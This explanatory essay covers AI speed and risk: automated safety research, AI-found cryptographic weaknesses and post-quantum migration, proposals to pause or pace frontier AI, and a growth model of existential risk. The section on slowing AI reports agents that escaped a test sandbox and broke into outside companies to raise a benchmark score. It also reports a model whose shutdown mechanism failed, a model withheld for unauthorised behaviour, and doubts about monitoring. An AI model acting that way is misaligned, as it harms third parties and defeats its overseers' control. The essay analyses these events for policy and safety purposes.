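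The main danger is that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors. AI can also speed up some protective work. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

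That limits how much time automated safety research can save, because a method that works on small models still needs testing on the models that could do harm. Legislators and the public also need information from inside the companies, and they get it late. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025. METR published its estimate 13 months later, without most of the evidence behind it.

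## Encryption: a planned replacement overtaken by faster progress

AI models have become good at mathematics as well as AI research, and in 2026 researchers used them to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Specialists had known for three decades that this cryptography might fail, but they expected quantum computers to break it. Governments had already scheduled its replacement, mostly for the early 2030s. Speed here means how soon someone can break the encryption in use, compared with how long its users need to replace it.

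Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, so that they can encrypt what they send. It also produces digital signatures, which show that a message or software update comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it. Bank logins, phone calls, cars and city power grids all rely on cryptography, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). For global risk, forged signatures are probably worse than stolen messages, because an attacker who can sign updates as a software company could damage every machine that accepts them.

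### Thirty years of warning

Public-key systems use calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product can take longer than the age of the universe. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a related one.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Longer keys would not help much. By the usual official ratings, doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes it about four billion times harder to break on an ordinary computer, but it is only about eight times harder to break with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break keys of either length.

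The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world follows, launched a public contest for such algorithms in 2016. Cryptographers submitted 82 designs by the end of 2017 and spent years trying to break each other's. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, chose four winners in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

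A quicker contest might have picked an insecure design. Rainbow was one of seven finalists in 2020, but in early 2022 a researcher recovered one of its keys over a weekend on a laptop. That summer, two researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core.

The contest took only eight of the 30 years between Shor's result and the first standards. Cryptographers spent some of the 22 years before it developing the mathematics they would need, but large quantum computers seemed far off and governments did little to plan a switch.

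### The deadlines before December 2026

In October 2026, NIST settled its timetable for retiring the old algorithms in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). After 2030, it will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). The 2024 draft had discouraged only the shorter keys from that date. After 2035, NIST will no longer approve either system, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

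Other deadlines were earlier. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), covers the most important federal systems outside national security. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the deadlines for national security purchases and for Google, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives the British deadline.

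| Systems | Requirement or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | Post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google's own systems | Complete the switch | 2029 |
| Most important US federal systems | Post-quantum key agreement | End of 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | Complete the switch | End of 2030 |
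| Everything that follows NIST standards | No RSA or elliptic curves | After 2035 |

### Mosca's inequality

Whether dates like these are early enough depends on more than when the code breaks. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted data now, store it and decrypt it years later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that adversaries are already doing the copying, in an advisory that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem into a simple inequality. Some data will be exposed if

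x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the migration to new cryptography takes, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the old cryptography. The formula resembles the comparison between when a danger arrives and how long protection takes to prepare, but it adds x because the last message sent under the old system must stay secret for x years after the migration ends.

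Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years (x) and its migration to new encryption takes eight (y). If its current encryption will hold for 20 years (z), the hospital has two years to spare, because x + y is 18. The table keeps x and y the same and shortens only z.

| Years until the code breaks (z) | x + y − z | Records exposed while still sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | None |
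| 12 | 6 | Those sent between year 2 and year 8 |
| 5 | 13 | Those sent between five years ago and year 8 |

When z is positive, x + y − z gives the number of years of exposed data, assuming the eavesdropper has saved everything. If the code breaks in year 5, even an instant migration would leave five years of past records exposed, because the hospital can't take back copies that someone else has made. It would still protect the other eight years of records. Without it, an attacker could read messages from the last three of those years as soon as the hospital sent them.

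Signatures are different because a forger can't use a future break to plant a false update today. For most of them, the condition is just y > z. That may be why the executive order allows an extra year for signatures. Equipment with a verification key built into its hardware is an exception, because its makers have to choose an algorithm that will last as long as the equipment does.

The weak point is that nobody knows z, the time until current encryption can be broken. Planners estimated it mainly from progress in quantum computers, which are large, visible machines, but a mathematical discovery could shorten it without warning.

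### The discoveries of 2026

The first warning concerned HAWK, a digital signature design that nobody had deployed. NIST was considering it as an additional post-quantum standard, and experts had examined it for two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. One researcher found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, using 60 hours of the model's work and about $100,000 of usage. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

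HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The result was good for security because it removed a weak design before anyone relied on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such flaws, because the world was still moving to new algorithms.

On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical research on lattices, the area of mathematics behind two of the three new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for present systems but had less long-term confidence in this mathematics. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

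More serious news, about different algorithms, came two days later. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and on 3 December it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

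On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them as it would a programming mistake. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice research. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

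Both companies also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That is the best public evidence that the old schedule was too slow, because these companies know the details and have to pay for the faster migration. NIST has also said it will soon issue a faster timetable, according to Soghoian. But Britain kept its 2030 deadline, and Whitehouse said only that organisations should stop treating it as optional. Outsiders can't tell how much z has shrunk, but the official statements suggest it is still above zero for ordinary users.

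### Why migration takes years

An organisation first has to find where it uses cryptography, which may be in websites, door locks, payment terminals and software it bought from companies that no longer exist. The NSA's advisory begins with this inventory. Suppliers could make the inventory easier by listing the algorithms inside each product, but the US government's guidance on what such a list should contain is not due until March 2027.

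Then the organisation has to replace what it finds. A browser or phone that updates itself can switch without its owner noticing, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to the NCSC. Some older equipment can't accept new software. Encryption Consulting, which sells migration services, says companies routinely take years to replace security hardware and the small computers built into machines. The NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

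Both ends of a connection need compatible cryptography, so a bank or government department also depends on its suppliers. Under the June order, officials must propose a rule requiring federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Products for federal use also need certification, and the order gave NIST 180 days to speed up that process. NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish a pilot migration of some of its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved everything six months before that, probably because young companies with modern software have much less old equipment to replace.

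AI could speed up parts of this work, such as finding and replacing old algorithms in code. It can do much less about a sealed controller in a power station that engineers can reach only during a planned shutdown. Rushing is also risky, because a failed change to a hospital's or airport's network can shut it down as effectively as an attack. Soghoian fears a rapid upgrade as large as the one before 2000, when organisations corrected software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing.

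Organisations also cannot assume that this migration will be the last. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. It therefore recommends cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without replacing everything around it. Agility costs more at first, but it shortens every later migration.

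### What secrecy buys, and for how long

Anthropic published its attack on HAWK because nobody depended on the scheme. Publishing an attack on cryptography already in use would give attackers instructions years before many users could switch to a replacement. Withholding the method delays attacks by anyone who can't find the weakness independently. The companies have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks.

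This resembles the physicists' attempts at secrecy in 1939 and 1940, but here a defence already exists and the secret has to last only until people have installed it, though even that may be too long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that discovery depends more on a strong enough model than on a rare insight. They point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

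Suppose three other laboratories could make the discovery, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none of them has made it by the end of June 2027, about seven months after the statement, is 0.98^21, or 65%. By the end of 2030, after 49 months, it is 0.98^147, or about 5%. These rates are invented, and the real monthly chance would probably rise as models improve. A laboratory that repeated the discovery might also keep quiet or lack the means to exploit it. But if the rates are anywhere near right, secrecy could protect the companies' own migration much better than the governments' migrations.

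Rivals also learn from the warning that there is a weakness to find, which makes a search easier to justify. Soghoian reports that within two days of the NSA's advisory, experts were using its list of algorithms to guess which one was affected. Nobody has officially confirmed their guesses. Saying nothing would have protected the method better but given users no reason to hurry.

The secrecy also creates problems for users. Administrators who don't know which algorithm is weak can't replace that one first, so they have to treat replacing much of their cryptography as urgent. Independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weakness is, and Soghoian understands that those who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy.

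Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. If it did know, disclosing them earlier could have given everyone more time to migrate. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions.

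## Proposals to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and their critics have both tried to set the speed of AI progress, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. Their proposals range from a two-week wait to an indefinite ban. Speed here means how soon companies train and use models of a given capability.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety procedures and independent oversight. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

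No major laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The biologists of 1974 had put off experiments that had no commercial use yet, whereas AI companies already had paying customers and close competitors.

In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, which would have ended on a set date, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that companies could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Neither proposal explained how to check that laboratories in other countries had stopped.

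### Pacing the Frontier

The next appeal came from an AI company, Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

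A week later, AI company employees published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development by AI itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later counted 1,324 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

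The signers wanted governments and companies to have a way to slow development later. They did not ask anyone to stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and stresses that it would leave the present pace unchanged. Some signers had only a mild slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expected a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

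The letter's modesty helps explain why so many senior people signed it. It also makes their signatures weak evidence that they would accept a real delay.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Looking for such dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study how it happens and test remedies.

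This argument is good for technical research but weaker for law. Legislators did not need better models to start on the regulators and liability rules proposed in the 2023 letter. Amodei himself complains in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, a claim that METR's study of Anthropic later supported. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

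Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall, so the claim is an informed judgement by someone whose company does this research. The benefit depends entirely on researchers using the time this way, since extra time alone would only add to state risk.

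The September plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices during training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
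- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Musk, backed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax.

### A legal wait between models

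On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning the plan into law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or an internal training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

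The newest element is a limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Safety and security work therefore benefits from the new model first.

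How much the wait slows progress depends on how fast new models arrive. Suppose a new model makes research three times as fast as the old one, and the company keeps using the old one during the wait. During a 75-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 25 days, so the company loses 50 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses about nine.

| Time to the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
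|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 230 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 80 days |

These figures are invented, but they show why the rule suits the danger Amodei describes. The rule slows a company relatively little while models take half a year to build. If AI shortened that to a month, the 75-day wait would make each cycle more than two and a half times as long. The 14-day version is too short to matter much in either case.

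A company could get around the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and arguing that none is significantly more capable. To prevent this, regulators would need an agreed measure of capability and would have to add up small gains over time.

### The White House accord and talks with China

President Trump chose a lighter approach. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

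- controls inside the company that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports

The accord does not limit speed or create a legal duty, though it states that lawmakers may eventually want to write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

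China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited Washington the week before, and he and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei welcomes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents, citing the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Within days, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A hotline could help each government learn of an escaped model sooner, but it gives neither government a reason to train the next model more slowly.

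### What companies have delayed

OpenAI has done the most to show what a pause involves. After the July break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs had to wait for safer environments, and that safety research moved into them first.

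The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed another escape, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model's shutdown mechanism failed. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central halt system. The system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

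Noticing the problem may take much longer than stopping the model. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, which is plenty of time for an agent working at computer speed to do damage.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

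Anthropic was slower to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. By the end of November, according to Parekh, it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens already moved.

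The visible harm to the companies has been modest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing its first pause. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term effect. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered all training, and training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would set the company back by about six weeks.

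So companies can stop for weeks without losing their place among competitors. The evidence doesn't cover a year-long pause. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its models had escaped, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

Governments can also impose delays. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But delaying a release mainly protects against misuse by customers, and does little to slow recursive self-improvement if the company keeps using the model in its own research.

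### The race as a two-player game

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing jointly with rivals.

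A simple answer from game theory is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's, on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down.

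Verification changes this by letting each company slow down only as long as the other does. Suppose d is the probability that evaluators catch a company racing in secret early enough for its rival to start racing too. The company that cheats then gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so cheating is worse whenever d is above one third.

Verification has to be much better when a lead is worth more. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, evaluators would need to catch more than 78% of cheats in time. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead more valuable, because a company a few months ahead could use its better model to get further ahead. That is a reason to set up inspections before AI takes over more of the research.

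Companies may also fear losing control of their own models. If that fear cut the payoff from racing alone to 2, a company would prefer to slow down whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. It would then need reassurance about its rival more than a threat, and evaluators could provide that reassurance too.

Some of this checking has begun. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Redactions could matter a great deal, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. When evidence is redacted, a rival deciding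 whether to keep its own promise would need to trust evidence it can't see.

Checking another country's compliance is harder. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard the technology will be to control. Agreements would also involve more than two parties, and in 1939 one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the physicists' plan for secrecy.

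### If China keeps going

Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If American companies slowed down to gain the extra year or two he hopes for, they would lose their whole lead unless something slowed China as well.

His answer is to tighten export controls on advanced chips while seeking an agreement. Chinese developers may also slow down somewhat when American ones do, insofar as they learn from American models. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Neither effect is likely to stop Chinese progress, so the United States could probably slow down alone for months but not years, which is still long enough for a 75-day wait or a six-week delay.

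### Would a pause only store up a bigger jump?

Factories keep making chips when a laboratory stops training models. If hardware and ideas accumulate during a pause, the first model trained afterwards could be far more capable than the last one before it, and researchers would miss the intermediate models that might have revealed problems while those problems were still small.

A longer pause could lead to a larger jump. If effective compute kept growing out of public view at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, it would grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 in six weeks, 3.5 to 3.9 in six months, and 144 to 225 in two years.

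These are upper limits because companies with no new models to sell would buy fewer chips, and researchers find better algorithms partly by training large models. The jump after the pause wouldn't bring any capability sooner than uninterrupted progress would have. Regulators could reduce it further by letting companies raise training compute only in steps. A limit on the rate of progress avoids most of the problem because companies keep building intermediate models.

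A more radical version of this argument favours going faster now. If AI learns to do research while chips are still scarce, the shortage will hold back its self-improvement, whereas a later start would give it far more hardware to use. Society would also see the danger earlier. However, acceleration is certain to shorten the time before the most dangerous stage, and it may not make that stage any gentler. Acceleration looks unwise given that AI is already speeding up research and METR has found safety evidence inadequate.

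### Who gains and who decides

A pause could benefit the companies that asked for it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes how convenient it would be for Anthropic if competitors stopped developing while its own revenue kept coming in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure leads to bad outcomes, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

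Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small company far behind could keep catching up. The wait would also most affect whoever had just built the strongest model. Anthropic accepted some disadvantage by delaying its own training before any law required it. But a company near the top would still benefit from rules that made it harder for a close rival to overtake it, even if its concern for safety were real.

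Karpf's larger objection is that AI companies shouldn't set their own limits. Amodei largely accepts this, since he wants legislation and says society must have a say. Anthropic describes the voluntary steps as experiments that it could end, and the White House accord also leaves enforcement to the companies. Until a legislature acts, the only alternative to limits that companies set for themselves is no limits. Self-imposed limits are better, as long as they don't become an excuse to delay legislation.

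A slowdown would also lead to deaths if it postponed medical cures. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Fewer people would die if limits applied only to the newest models, because scientists could keep using existing ones, but there would still be some deaths, and more the longer the delay lasted.

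### What the extra time would buy

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows most clearly what work remains. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

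That kind of safety weakens as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples kept out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Companies could fix some of these weaknesses in weeks or months by closing gaps in monitoring, isolating training from the internet, protecting models against theft and rehearsing a shutdown. OpenAI used its pauses for this kind of work, and Anthropic plans to use its six weeks partly for security. A short delay can help here because engineers know what to build and can test whether it works.

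To find out whether a capable model has aims of its own, researchers would need tests that it can't pass by hiding its intentions, and nobody knows whether developing them will take one year or ten. An extra year or two would give researchers more attempts on models that are still too weak to do the worst damage, but it wouldn't guarantee a result.

Amodei's capability thresholds therefore matter more than any fixed number of days, because they would tie the next step to progress in safety. They would also be harder to enforce. Companies can measure capability with hundreds of benchmarks, but METR's doubts about detection suggest that nobody yet has an equally good measure of safety.

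## Growth models: whether faster progress overall lowers the total risk

Economists have also asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if all technology, not just frontier AI, advanced faster or slower. The main work on this question is *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner drafted in 2024 and revised in December 2025. They conclude that faster progress overall usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while. Speed here means the yearly rise in the overall level of technology, which they measure by the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.

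### Dividing the hazard by the speed

In the simplest version of the model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level brings dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as fast vaccine development. The hazard reflects the balance between them.

Suppose technology stands at level 100 and rises by two units a year, and the hazard is 0.1% a year. Getting from 100 to 101 takes half a year, so that unit adds 0.05% to cumulative risk. At four units a year it takes a quarter of a year and adds 0.025%. For each unit of technology, therefore,

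risk added = hazard at that level ÷ speed at that level

Adding this up over every level from today's upwards gives cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. This sum adds up risk over levels of technology instead of the usual years. As long as technology keeps rising, it passes through each level once. Faster progress adds no new levels and only shortens the time spent at some of them.

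If cumulative risk is finite, acceleration must lower it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite total leaves it infinite. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the total finite, which gives the world a chance of survival. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard in year t is 1/t and the total is infinite, but if A grows with the square of time, the hazard is 1/t² and the total is finite.

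In this model, a jump to a riskier level of technology lets people skip the time they would have spent at risk on the way to that level, which they would have reached anyway. But the jump also makes next year's hazard higher than it would have been, so people living through the acceleration might think it was making the world more dangerous.

Permanent stagnation, by contrast, fixes the hazard at its current level, and any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Going back to an earlier state of the world would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

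This reasoning ranks paths by whether a catastrophe ever happens and ignores when. A society that stopped advancing for good at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced further and then stopped at 0.1% would last 1,000. The model ranks them equally because neither survives forever, but most people would much prefer the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy if the world never becomes safe.

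### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

The case for acceleration therefore depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. Technology has probably raised the hazard so far, so expecting it to fall could be wishful thinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can fall because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. A second car adds less to a family's life than the first, and people have more to lose when they can expect a longer and richer future.

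In their illustrative version, society chooses x, the share of its possible consumption that it keeps. It gives up the rest by banning risky products or paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard is

δ = constant × A × x²

If technology doubles and society gives up nothing, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption constant and spends the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. Growth therefore makes the world more dangerous by default but also lets society become safer without becoming poorer. If safety spending were so much less effective that even the whole gain could not reduce the hazard, only consumption falling towards zero would prevent a catastrophe.

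A planner who weighs consumption against survival at first gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and value every gain. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up more and more. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Aschenbrenner first worked out the idea in a draft that he announced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, where the curve appeared for moderate values of the model's parameters.

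The 2024 simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with technology growing by 2% a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today, peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 and then declines, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

To see what speed does, suppose technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years. The world skips a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year, and the risk it avoids is

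0.001 × (1 + growth over the decade, averaged) × 10 ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk, so lowering X by 0.011 multiplies that chance by e^0.011, or about 1.011. This raises it from 65% to about 65.7%. The gain is small because a 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43, and over 90% of that risk comes after the peak, spread over centuries of slow decline.

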